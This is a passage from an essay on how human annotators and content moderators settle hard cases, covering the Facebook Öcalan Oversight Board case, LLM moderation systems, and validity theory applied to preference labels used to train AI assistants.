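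The interviews show more contact between peers than the hierarchy suggests. When deadlines were tight, companies skipped the training for a new project, and newcomers learned by sitting next to someone experienced. Annotators also set up WhatsApp groups where they asked each other and their seniors for help, though most companies prohibited personal messaging apps for work. Problems reached the client only if annotators, quality analysts and team leads couldn't solve them first. Many of these problems were about crashing software, but annotators could use the same channels to ask about gravel. Someone who learns by watching a colleague picks up that colleague's shortcuts along with the client's rules, so a team can develop shared habits that no client approved.

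Wang and colleagues cite Miceli and colleagues and present their own findings as consistent with that paper's. They had therefore read the earlier interpretation before they analysed their own interviews, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker confirmation than if the two groups had reached it separately.

Freelancers on online platforms may have even less room to question a task. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three platforms in Venezuela and a company in Argentina, drawing on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, 41 of them with workers. Companies have managers who can pass on a question, but on platforms algorithms do much of the overseeing. Miceli and Posada found that poverty and dependence on the work left people little choice but to follow instructions without questioning them. They contrast this with the "wisdom of crowds",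 which requires a diverse group of people who judge independently.

### Negotiation, instruction and guessing

Recent theoretical papers disagree about how labels are made. *Position* (2026) argues that people construct them through communication, agreement and alignment among everyone involved. *Discipline and Label* (2024) puts more weight on rank, arguing that in practice domain experts and developers define the truth and then convey it to the workers. The fieldwork mostly supports the second description, but not in every case.

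An annotator and a guideline author negotiate a label only if the annotator's reasons could have changed the answer. They don't need equal power, and the author can still make the final decision. If the author would have given the same answer regardless, the author has issued an instruction. If no answer is available and the annotator predicts what the author would want, the annotator is guessing. Negotiation, instruction and guessing can happen in sequence, and the gas-station project had at least two of them at once. Annotators changed the list of vehicles, so the team did negotiate, but over a guess about what someone outside the discussion would want.

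| Case | Who decided | Could annotators change the answer? | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons on damaged cars | Ali and Eva, from the client's PDF | Apparently not | The managers' reading of the client's instructions |
| Vehicles at the gas station | Team leader and quality analyst, after annotators' suggestions | Yes, with approval | The team's shared guess about the client's wishes |
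| Grass and gravel | The client, after delivery | One tried and failed | A rule the client added late |
| Ages and ethnicities of faces | Each annotator | Nobody asked | The annotator's own judgment, within the client's categories |

Full negotiation is easier to find where the labellers are colleagues with some standing. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021), by Michael Muller and colleagues, studies labelling teams that include domain experts and distinguishes three ways of working, which *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) summarizes. In principled design, the team specifies its guidelines before labelling begins. In iterative design, it refines them during labelling. In improvisational design, which is more open-ended, the team works out what it is labelling as it goes along. The study drew on interviews with fifteen data scientists, so it describes the process mainly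 from the perspective of people with a say in the design.

The iterative pattern comes closest to negotiation, because a hard case can lead the team to change the rule. But guidelines can also be refined iteratively without negotiation, as when a client adds a distinction between grass and gravel after seeing the first batch. The difference is whether the person who found the hard case has any influence over the change.

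In *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers worked this way as peers to identify the human values in Anthropic's published preference data. They held several rounds of discussion and trial coding, and agreed on a procedure for resolving discrepancies. Then all five coded the same 200 items separately and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, which shows that they had come to apply their categories alike. Alpha is a chance-corrected measure of agreement, like kappa, that works for more than two people. They went on to code 6,501 items. However, they were naming the values in each item rather than choosing the better response, and as researchers on their own project they were in a very different position from a freelancer with a daily target.

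The headache example falls somewhere in between. The annotator influenced the ruling by raising the case. But if the author would have ruled the same way had she argued for the response that sent the user to a pharmacist, then by this stricter test she consulted the author without negotiating. Her label and her colleagues' later labels would then record an instruction that the author stated only after she asked.

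If she hadn't asked, she might have guessed that the company would prefer the cautious response, since companies tend to worry about medical advice. Her label would then record her prediction of the author's preference, rather than her own preference or the author's actual one, and her colleagues might well make the same prediction for the same reason. This is a particular risk where developers test annotators against the researchers' own answers or drop those who disagree too often, as OpenAI did. The developer wants to find people with good judgment, but these practices give annotators an incentive to work out what the developer thinks.

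### From images to preference labels

The findings about how the work is organized probably apply fairly well to preference labeling, since developers also buy preference labels through vendors with their own managers. An annotator whose income depends on a client's approval has a reason to defer, whether she is drawing polygons or comparing essays.

Some work on language models also resembles image labelling quite closely. Coyne discusses a 2022 DeepMind project in which annotators judged whether a response broke specific rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". They had to decide whether a case belonged in a named category, as they would when labelling a damaged door. Disputes about where the category ends could plausibly go up the same chain of reviewers and managers.

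When annotators label images of cars, the client can list the parts in advance, and hard cases tend to recur at the same boundaries. Users can ask a chatbot anything, so when annotators compare its responses, each hard case may have little in common with the last. Annotators might ask more questions as a result, but they might also ask fewer, because someone who meets a new difficulty on every page can't keep asking and still meet a target. She may decide on her own, as the annotators did with the faces. Preference labels could therefore depend less on rulings than image labels do, and more on private judgment and guessing.

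Preference labels are also harder to check than bounding boxes. A reviewer can see at a glance that a box has missed a pedestrian, but checking a preference label usually means reading both responses and making the judgment again. If the reviewer reaches a different answer, that doesn't show that the first judgment was careless.

A preference label also preserves less of what the annotators worked out. After the gas-station discussion, a client could see from the list of categories that the team had decided to separate SUVs from cars, but a choice between A and B doesn't show what the annotators decided in making it.

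Finally, the client may want something different. The buyer of car images wants annotators to apply its own categories, so it is paying for deference. Anthropic's researchers in 2022 mostly wanted annotators' own judgment, so deference would have defeated the purpose. OpenAI's annotators, who had a chat room for their questions, may also have had more influence than those in Sofia. It is hard to tell from studies of image labelling that predate ChatGPT whether someone working for a vendor today has any comparable access.

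### How far a few dozen interviews go

Interviews and visits are good for showing how something happens. Elisabeth described specifically where questions go, and the managers and practitioners whom Miceli and colleagues interviewed elsewhere recognized the same layers. One clear example, the grass-and-gravel case, is enough to show that a client can enforce a rule it never wrote down.

The fieldwork can't establish how often this happens. Miceli and colleagues report that questions went to superiors more than to peers, but they didn't count the questions. They also observed some "democratic alignment" within teams and recorded it as one of their 28 initial themes before choosing imposition as the central one. They acknowledge that this choice was interpretive. Other researchers with the same notes might have given more weight to the gas-station team's debate about SUVs.

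For the question of how companies settle hard cases, the effective sample is also smaller than 24, because eight interviews at one company mostly describe the same procedure. The researchers observed two companies directly. If only half of all annotation companies sent questions upward, two companies chosen at random would both do so a quarter of the time. The researchers also didn't choose these two at random. They chose companies that aimed to employ disadvantaged people, partly because such companies were the most willing to let them in and partly because they expected power to be more visible there.

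Language was also a problem in Sofia, where eight of the ten interviewees listed as annotators worked. Several spoke limited English and gave simplified answers, and a colleague translated for some interviews. An annotator in that position may call the labels obvious because they are, or because that is the easiest thing to say in front of a co-worker. In India, a recruitment agency found the annotators, and Wang and colleagues relied on what the annotators remembered and chose to tell them.

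None of these studies compared labels before and after a manager's answer, so they also can't show how many labels the hierarchy changed. An annotator who followed an instruction might have given the same label without it, as Ali's team apparently would have for most of the faces.

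## What content moderation shows about rules and rulings

The annotation companies that researchers visited kept no record of who settled a hard case or why. Content moderation, in which a social media platform decides which posts to take down, is better documented in public. Facebook has described how it turns rules into decisions, journalists have interviewed its moderators and obtained its training documents, and an outside board has examined some of the results. In one of the board's cases, moderators had worked for about three years without guidance that allowed the post they took down. Users couldn't have noticed that the guidance was missing, because the published rule had never mentioned it.

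### From a public rule to a decision

Facebook's Community Standards are its public rules on what users may not post. Moderators also work from longer internal guidelines, which the company calls internal implementation standards. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019), based on interviews with a dozen current and former employees of a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, describes another document of about 15,000 words, called "Known Questions". It gave moderators extra guidance on difficult cases and was in effect a collection of rulings. Moderators had to consult it daily until 2018, when Facebook merged it into the internal guidelines.

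Many of the public rules started as rulings too. According to Vice's 2018 investigation *The Impossible Job*, which drew on leaked training documents, the Community Standards largely grew out of thousands of crises whose outcomes Facebook later wrote down as rules. Moderators escalate posts they can't classify, and the hardest ones reach a team called Risk and Response. If no written policy fits, the team sometimes makes a "spirit of the policy" decision in line with earlier ones. The policy team then tries to write a new rule or adjust an old one so that moderators everywhere treat similar posts alike. During the MeToo movement, for example, some women's accounts of sexual abuse technically broke the rules, but the policy team thought people should be able to share them.

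In *Hard Questions*, a 2018 post, Silver, then Facebook's vice president of operations, describes the system as more orderly. According to the post, new moderators got at least 80 hours of training with a live instructor and then practised on a replica of the real system. Once they were working, managers in each office gave them guidance, and policy experts answered their questions at weekly check-ins. Facebook audited a sample of decisions every week and also audited the auditors.

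Silver wrote that, in theory, two people reviewing the same post would always make the same decision. She accepted that judgments could vary where a policy wasn't prescriptive enough, and proposed clearer policies to fix this. Facebook therefore wanted moderators to apply one stated standard regardless of their own opinions, which is prescriptive labelling. Monika Bickert, who led the policy team, told Vice that the company asked moderators whether a post met the criteria, not whether they found it hateful.

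Dave Willner, Facebook's first head of content policy, told Vice that the company tested telling moderators to "use your judgment" and compared the answers of pairs who couldn't see each other's. They often disagreed. Willner concluded that "If you can't ensure consistency, Facebook functionally has no policy." That is probably right for a company that has to enforce a rule, but someone trying to find out what people consider hateful would have treated the disagreement as the result.

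Moderators describe the work as less orderly than Silver does. In Phoenix, a moderator with a question raised his hand, and a "subject matter expert", who earned a dollar an hour more, came over to help. Getting help took time, and managers asked a moderator to explain himself if his daily total fell into the 200s, although Silver insisted that there were no quotas and Newton agrees that there was no formal one. One of Vice's sources said that moderators constantly asked each other how they read the hate speech policy.

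Facebook also changed its hate speech training material more than 20 times in five months, and Vice found that the company added only some of its internal changes to its public rules. In January 2019, Facebook told moderators to make allowances for a recent breakup when a post expressed hatred of a gender. "I hate all men" still broke the rules on its own, but no longer did after news of a breakup. A moderator could therefore have correctly removed the breakup post in December and correctly left it up in February.

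### What an accuracy score measures

Facebook told its contractors to put "accuracy" above everything else. As Newton explains, a decision counted as accurate if the auditors agreed with it. The target in Phoenix was 95%, and the site was at about 92% in early 2019. A moderator told Vice that anyone below 98% faced consequences, and Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that a site in Tampa regularly missed a 98% target.

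A Phoenix moderator whom Newton calls Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week. A quality assurance worker at the same contractor checked 50 or 60 of them, and Facebook employees reviewed some of those checks. With 55 audited decisions, a score of 92% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so Miguel's weekly score could move several points without any change in his work.

Miguel's more basic complaint was that "accuracy is only judged by agreement." If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, he said, the contractor would get credit for a correct decision. The score measures how often a moderator agrees with someone trained on the same documents. It can reveal carelessness or a misread rule, but not a mistake that the auditor shares.

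Scoring also affects how people decide. Moderators had to give the right reason for removing a post as well as the right verdict, and a mismatch on the reason lowered their score. Trainers told them to consider each post as a whole, but a moderator whom Vice calls Marcus said the scoring pushed everyone towards "the most clearly defined lines", because those were the safest to defend. The annotators OpenAI screened for agreement with its researchers had a similar incentive.

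### The guidance that Facebook misplaced

*Öcalan's isolation* is the Oversight Board's decision in case 2021-006-IG-UA. The Board is an independent body that reviews Facebook's decisions about individual posts, including those on Instagram, which Facebook owns. The case concerns Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that the United States, the European Union and Turkey class as terrorist. Turkey has imprisoned him on the island of Imrali since 1999. Facebook had put him and the PKK on its list of dangerous individuals and organizations.

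In 2017, partly because of international concern about Öcalan's treatment, Facebook wrote internal guidance that let users discuss the conditions of a listed person's confinement. Facebook failed to transfer this guidance when it moved to a new review system in 2018. It remained in a training annex, but moderators would have struggled to find it during ordinary work, and Facebook hadn't shared it across its policy team.

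The post was a photo of Öcalan with the words "y'all ready for this conversation", which a user in the United States shared on Instagram on January 25, 2021. The caption invited people to discuss ending his solitary confinement, and suggested hunger strikes, protests, legal action, op-eds, reading groups and memes. It didn't call for his release, mention the PKK or endorse violence. Facebook's software flagged the post, and a moderator removed it on February 12 as a call to action in support of Öcalan and the PKK.

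The public rule was the Community Standard on Dangerous Individuals and Organizations, which also applied on Instagram. At the time, it banned "support or praise" for such people and groups, without defining support. The user appealed. Facebook replied that it couldn't review the appeal because the pandemic had reduced its capacity, but a second moderator looked at the post anyway and reached the same decision as the first.

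The user then appealed to the Oversight Board. By the company's account, the Board selected the case on April 20. While preparing its explanation for the Board, Facebook came across the 2017 guidance, and it restored the post on April 23, 70 days after removing it. On July 8 the Board overturned the removal. It also recommended that Facebook restore the guidance immediately and train all moderators on it. Only the verdict on the post was binding, but in August Facebook agreed to carry out the recommendation within two weeks.

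| Period | Did the published rule mention the exception? | Could moderators readily find it? | What happened to a post about a listed person's confinement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2018 | No | Yes, under the old review system | The guidance allowed it |
| 2018 to mid-2021 | No | No | Two moderators judged that this one broke the rules |
| From August 2021 | Not yet, though Facebook promised an addition by the end of the year | Yes, once Facebook had restored the guidance | The guidance allowed it again |

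The correct label for this kind of post depended on a document that the public had never seen. An outsider who compared the published rule with moderators' decisions could not have known that anything had gone missing. Bickert had assured users in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (April 2018) that the public standards now "closely mirror" the internal ones. The Board found that the public standards in 2021 still left out this exception and the internal definition of a call to action in support of a listed group.

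The case is less clear-cut than it looks in the table, because the Board thought the post was allowable even without the guidance. In its view, calling for a discussion of solitary confinement is not support for a terrorist. If so, the moderators misread the public rule, and the missing guidance would only have prevented that mistake. But two moderators did count the post as support, and the guidance was meant to settle that kind of doubt.

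Nobody knows how many other posts Facebook removed by mistake. The company told the Board that it was "not technically feasible" to count them, and it didn't collect error rates for individual rules or for exceptions that existed only in internal guidance. The case shows that a lost ruling can go unnoticed for years, but not how many labels the loss changed.

The review met Silver's ideal, because two people saw the same post and made the same decision. An auditor who didn't know about the guidance would have marked both decisions correct. The Board concluded that Facebook learned of the problem only because this user appealed, so three years of quality control had evidently missed it.

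Moderators' material also didn't match policy in another case. In late 2018, Facebook denied a New York Times report that a paperwork error had let an extremist group in Myanmar stay on the platform, but conceded that "one outdated training deck" had been in circulation.

### Whether the missing guidance reached the classifiers

Moderators' decisions also train the software that looks for violations. The Board therefore recommended that Facebook check its automated systems and, where necessary, remove training data that came from failures to apply the guidance. Facebook (2021) declined, explaining that moderators reach a verdict by answering a series of guiding questions and that those answers help train the software. The 2017 guidance was one of the additional resources that help moderators interpret content, not one of the questions, so the company concluded that no training data came directly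 from it and that its absence had not affected the automated systems.

This reasoning seems weak. Suppose one of the guiding questions is whether a post supports a dangerous person. A moderator who has read the guidance answers no for the Öcalan post, and one who hasn't may well answer yes, so the guidance can change the training data without changing the question. The effect on the software may still have been tiny, since posts about prison conditions are presumably a very small share of what moderators review. But the reason Facebook gave was where it had filed the guidance, and checking the labels would have provided better evidence.

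A developer who looked only at a reward model's training data could make the same mistake about rulings given in a chat room.

### Policy text and past cases in place of moderators

Platforms are handing more moderation decisions to language models. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Meta said it would cut back on outside moderators and had started testing tools built on such models. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* reports that the published rules aren't due to change and that people will still handle account appeals. Meta plans to deploy the new systems once they "consistently perform better than our current methods", according to Social Media Today. To establish that, Meta needs a standard for correct decisions, and the obvious one is the judgment of people who know the policy.

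Two research papers from other companies suggest what might happen to rulings in systems like these. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), from the music service Spotify, describes the simpler approach. In the older arrangement, annotators label thousands of posts under a policy, and a model learns from their labels. With a policy prompt, developers give a language model the text of the policy and the post and ask for a verdict, so they don't need a labelled training set.

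A model working from a policy prompt can apply a ruling only if someone has written it there, whereas human moderators can also pick one up from a colleague or a weekly meeting. One advantage is that a new ruling applies to every post from the moment it is added, and no moderator can miss the announcement. Deletions also apply to every later post, so if someone had dropped the sentence about prison conditions from a prompt, the model would have made all later decisions without it. Comparing the two versions would at least have revealed the change.

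The wording of the prompt can also change decisions unintentionally. Palla and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classify 2,115 playlist requests, which moderators had already labelled, under differently worded versions of the same policies. The model was almost equally accurate with a version that had altered punctuation (78.90%) and one that had shorter phrasing (78.97%), but it gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. For those requests, a small edit to the policy had much the same effect as a ruling, though nobody had considered the case.

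Palla and colleagues suggest keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to a prompt and the reason for it. They also recommend testing prompts on a library of difficult cases. Human rulings remain important because the accuracy figures measure agreement with the moderators' labels. If those moderators had worked without some guidance, the best-scoring prompt would be the one that reproduced the effects of that omission.

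*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system that moderates posts using past decisions instead of policy text. It comes from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote. A model first condenses a new post into its main claim, its topic and the phrases most likely to matter. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 that moderators have labelled. It chooses the most common label among those that are similar enough. If none is similar enough, a person decides.

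Moderators change CaseLaw's policy by relabelling its stored cases. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then introduced four exemptions, including one for purely educational legal information and one for factual discussion of a single person. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. CaseLaw's average recall, the share of posts at each level that it labelled correctly, fell from 83.9% to 82.8%. A fine-tuned model, apparently not retrained on the new labels, fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. Because CaseLaw could draw on the relabelled cases, the comparison mostly shows that relabelling cases is an effective way to pass on a new policy.

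CaseLaw records a ruling as the label on a stored case. The library also holds the moderator's reason, but only for auditing, and it doesn't affect the vote. Suppose moderators had stored the Öcalan post as safe because it debated prison conditions. A later post that described his cell and then praised his armed campaign might be similar enough for the stored case to count towards labelling it safe. A human judge could point out that the reason for the earlier ruling doesn't apply to the later post. Each stored case has its own similarity threshold, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

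Lu and colleagues warn that many near-identical cases can amplify mistakes their labels share. If moderators applied one bad ruling to a hundred similar posts, all 16 votes could come from those posts.

Xiaohongshu also controls quality through agreement. Twenty senior moderators labelled the initial cases, and a batch entered the library only if a blind second review of a tenth of its cases showed more than 95% agreement. As in Phoenix, this confirms that moderators apply the policy the same way, but it would not detect a mistake they all made.

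### How far the comparison holds

Facebook openly enforces a policy, so nobody takes a moderator's removal of a post as evidence that the public dislikes it, and a ruling that changes the decision is a normal part of the job. People often describe preference labels as a record of what people like, although OpenAI's researchers said openly that they wanted annotators to agree with the researchers' own judgments. If a label is supposed to record what people like, a ruling changes what the label means. Moderation is therefore a good guide to how unwritten guidance gets into labels, but not to whether it belongs there.

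Moderation also lets outsiders object, because a user can see that her post was removed and appeal. A user of an assistant never learns that an annotator rejected the response she would have wanted. Suppose the ruling on painkiller questions, which told annotators to prefer the response that stated the dose, was lost when a vendor changed its labelling software. New annotators might choose the response that referred the user to a pharmacist, agree with one another, and pass every audit. Users might then complain that the assistant was unhelpful, but they would have no reason to suspect that a ruling was missing.

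This difference is easy to overstate. The Öcalan appeal succeeded only after Facebook had told the user that no review was possible, and by then the guidance had been missing for about three years. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes workshops with 33 people who work on or study moderation. Participants agreed that good moderation should be consistent, transparent and accountable, with real opportunities to challenge mistakes, and that technology companies repeatedly fall short. The Board suggested publishing the exceptions so that users could point out when moderators failed to apply them. Developers could likewise publish their rulings for annotators, even without an appeals process.

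Moderators record a reason for each removal, which gives a company some chance of noticing when they suddenly start removing more posts under one rule. Even Facebook only began collecting these reasons in 2017. A preference label normally records the choice without a reason.

The comparison with content moderation works best for questions like the one about painkillers, where a company has to decide what its assistant may say. It is much weaker when one response is better written or is the only one to get a sum right. Annotators can usually settle those pairs without a ruling, so there is no guidance to misplace.

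## What a preference label can be said to measure

Two Facebook moderators who lacked the same piece of guidance wrongly judged the same post a violation, and their agreement made the mistake harder to spot. Psychologists therefore distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is how far repeated or parallel measurements give the same result, and validity is how far a measurement captures what its users claim it does. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper about using language models as judges, links poor reliability to random errors and poor validity to systematic ones.

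A construct is the property a tester is trying to measure. For a preference label, the construct could be what the annotator likes, what the public would like, how good the response is by some outside standard, or what the guideline author would choose. Deciding between these requires an account of what measuring involves, and theorists disagree about that.

### Treating the interpretation as a hypothesis

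An employer who uses a block-stacking test only to predict job performance can check the test by comparing scores with later performance. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with tests that have no such outcome to check against. In their example, test scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

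The two interpretations lead to different predictions. If the test measures anxiety, it should also predict how much students sweat when their money is threatened, and high scorers should seem tense to their fraternity brothers. If the scores are unrelated to career aims, ambition is an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of laws that connects a construct to observations a nomological network. In their view, testers adopt an interpretation with more or less support but never prove it.

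The same test applies to the headache label, which the annotator gave after the guideline author had ruled for stating the dose. If her label measures what people want, people who never heard of the ruling should mostly choose the answer that states the dose too. If it measures compliance with the ruling, the team's labels should switch around the day the ruling went out, and only on pairs that it covers. A question about a herbal supplement with no leaflet would be a good test case, because the ruling doesn't cover it and public taste presumably doesn't change where the ruling stops applying.

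Cronbach and Meehl also discuss research that gave people the same test under the instructions "tell the truth" and "make yourself look good to an employer". If a passing influence like this changes the scores a lot, the scores are a poor guide to how someone typically behaves. In the earlier example, a ruling moves the dose from 40 votes in 100 to 95, which is a large change.

After coaching, a test still measures a pupil's thinking if the coaching improved her thinking in school as well as her score, but not if it raised only the score. Similarly, consulting the guideline author needn't spoil a label. Perhaps the author pointed out that users who get no answer tend to guess, and this made the annotator better at seeing what users need. Her judgments on other medical questions, which the ruling doesn't cover, should then move closer to what users themselves say. If they don't, she has probably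 just learned which answer is accepted.

An expert's answers need validating too, so checking labels against them doesn't establish what the labels measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as compulsively rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. A test that agreed with such ratings might only be measuring "social stimulus value to psychiatrists". Developers run the same risk when they use their own researchers' choices as gold labels for helpfulness.

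Later theorists tied validity more closely to use. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes validation as scientific inquiry into what scores mean. *Theory Under Construction*, a book chapter on assessing student writing, credits Messick with the standard modern definition, in which validity belongs to the "inferences and actions" that people base on scores. Under this definition, a test can be valid for one use and not for another. The label for the dose might be a sound basis for training an assistant to follow company policy on medicines, but a bad basis for telling journalists that users prefer direct medical answers.

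### Whether the attribute must exist and cause the label

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that validity theory had come to focus too much on evidence and correlation, and they propose a simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury expand. A painted thermometer that always shows 20 degrees doesn't measure temperature, even in a room that is at 20 degrees.

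After the ruling, the annotator would choose the response that gives the dose whether or not she liked it. If she does like it, her label matches her preference but doesn't measure it, because a different preference would have produced the same label. The label doesn't measure the public's preference either, unless the author consulted that preference in some way before ruling.

This standard is demanding and hard to apply directly, because nobody can observe what caused a label. To show that preferences cause the labels, a developer would have to vary the guidance, compare groups and rule out other explanations, which is more or less what Cronbach and Meehl recommended. The two accounts differ a good deal on what validity is, but less on what a careful developer should do. The causal account adds the useful question, for any label, of what would have had to be different for the annotator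 to choose the other response.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this tradition to machine learning. They complain that computer scientists often confuse a construct with its operationalization, the procedure used to measure it. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but an arrest also depends on where the police look for crime. Similarly, "the annotator clicked A" is an operationalization of "A is more helpful", and inferring the second from the first requires an argument.

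Part of that argument concerns errors. If someone measures a person's height many times with an unbiased ruler, the average approaches the true height. Jacobs and Wallach contrast this with heights on dating websites, where men and women both exaggerate and men exaggerate more. Averaging more profiles won't remove the exaggeration. A team's labels after a shared ruling are more like the dating profiles when they are used to measure public preference.

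Jacobs and Wallach also point out that some constructs, such as fairness, are "essentially contested", so people disagree about what the word means as well as how to measure it. "Helpful" may well be another. One person thinks a helpful assistant saves the user a trip to the pharmacist, and another thinks it sends the user to someone who can ask about other medicines. They mean different things by the word, so more labels won't settle their disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach want developers to treat this openly as a dispute about values. A ruling on a disputed label does settle which meaning the team will use, though people usually don't describe it that way.

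### Preferences that people form when asked

Borsboom and colleagues' first condition, that the attribute exists, is a problem for preference labels even without a ruling. In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often construct a preference while answering. The review opens with a joke about three umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence on preferences favours the last umpire's view.

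Some of that evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets, using chips worth 25 cents. In one typical pair, the safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

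These gamblers preferred one bet when choosing between the two and the other when pricing them, so it is hard to say which they "really" preferred. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments meant to discredit the finding but reproduced it. Slovic and colleagues traced much of the effect to the type of answer requested. People who set a price start from the amount they could win, while people who choose focus more on the odds.

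A related effect appears in comparisons, the usual format for preference labels. Researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. When people choose, they seem to give more weight to the attribute that is easiest to defend. If that attribute is safety in medical questions, annotators comparing the two headache responses might favour the pharmacist more often than their separate ratings of each response would suggest. This is a guess based on the road safety result, and it would be inexpensive to test.

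Slovic's claim covers choices that are complex, important or unfamiliar, so it may not apply when one response is simply wrong. Economists also eliminated these preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Annotators get plenty of repetition and feedback too, but when the feedback comes from a guideline author, they may become consistent by learning that author's standard. Their consistency is therefore not good evidence that they already had a preference.

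Stability over time doesn't show that a label measures an annotator's own preference. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and returned to baseline within a week, or in one experiment within 15 minutes. A ruling doesn't fade like that if the team keeps applying it, so labels that follow a ruling could be steadier than the preferences they replaced.

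A constructed preference, one that an annotator forms on the spot, can still exist by the time she clicks and can still cause the click. The label then measures her preference at that moment and under that procedure, which is a legitimate claim, though narrower than developers usually want.

Slovic also reports a proposal for constructing preferences well. Economists survey people about the value of things like wetlands, which hardly anyone has a price for. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that survey designers should work as "architects" who help people build a defensible view, rather than as archaeologists who uncover one. The philosopher Douglas MacLean similarly argued that doctors help construct their patients' preferences whether they mean to or not, and have to do so without dominating them.

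A guideline author could act as an architect. When the annotator asks about painkillers, the author might ask her what the user will probably do if the assistant gives no dose, and whether the leaflet's warning deals with the danger. If she then prefers the response that gives the dose, the preference is hers, although she had help. The author in the example instead told her which response to prefer. Even if the author had asked those questions, the annotator's considered preference might differ from the preferences of most users, who never have such a conversation.

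### Extension, evidence and authority

So far the question has been what causes a label. Coyne, a philosopher, asks what role developers give the annotators who produce it, and distinguishes three. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment. They can provide evidence, either about facts, such as whether a statement is true, or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they can have authority, so that their decision, like a vote, gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are. Coyne describes annotators in this third role as a "mini-legislature".

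A single annotator has no such standing. Coyne thinks a group could gain it if the developer chose its members at random, or so that they represented the population, and agreed to be bound by their decisions. In "jury learning", for example, a developer chooses which groups of annotators determine a classifier's verdict, and in what proportions.

Each role calls for a different way of running the work.

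| Annotators' role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy | Designers' gold labels, agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict per case |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Whether the response is true, given what they know | Agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict per case |
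| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of what others think | Whether most people would find it offensive | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share of annotators on each side |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Whether the system should be able to produce it | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

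Agreement among annotators is a good sign only when the question has one correct answer. If a community splits 60 to 40 over the headache question, its annotators should disagree too, and a developer who removes the minority as unreliable discards the split that the labels should have measured.

Coyne calls a mix of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". Authority depends on annotators being independent of the designers. But a developer who wants extension will select people for agreeing with the designers, train them on worked examples and overrule them when they stray, each of which removes that independence. If a representative panel were voting on whether assistants may state medicine doses, a ruling from the guideline author would be like an official telling voters which box to tick.

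This seems right for any one judgment, but both ideas could still apply at different stages. Coyne describes a variant of AI training in which a representative body writes the principles and an AI model applies them. The model then extends the body's judgment instead of the designers'. Human annotators could apply the principles instead. For example, a public panel might decide about medicine doses, and annotators would apply its decision and send hard cases back.

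Evidence and extension also usually conflict, because the annotators would have two different targets. They don't conflict when the designers themselves want to match an outside standard, such as the community's view. Authority and evidence are easier to combine. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to be right and partly because of how the jurors were chosen.

Coyne puts InstructGPT under extension, which is hard to dispute because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Bai and colleagues' work at Anthropic goes under evidence, because they mostly left annotators to judge for themselves. It is less clear what their labels were evidence of. Selecting annotators for the sophistication of their conversations makes sense if there is a right answer that thoughtful people are better at finding. Getting most of the data from about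 20 people is not a sensible way to learn what the public wants.

Neither project fits its category perfectly. InstructGPT's candidate annotators rated their own ability to spot speech that various groups would find sensitive, which looks more like a search for evidence. Coyne criticises Anthropic for diluting the annotators' judgment with the researchers' own by running a Slack channel "to discuss hard cases". Bai and colleagues describe a different purpose for the channel, but some instructions they sent over it affected which response should win, so the criticism still holds, though on slightly different evidence.

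Vague instructions produce another failure, which Coyne calls fragmentation. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator could take this as a request for company policy, another for her own opinion and another for the community's standards. A developer who pools their labels mixes all three, and some of the disagreement between annotators will come from their different readings of the instructions.

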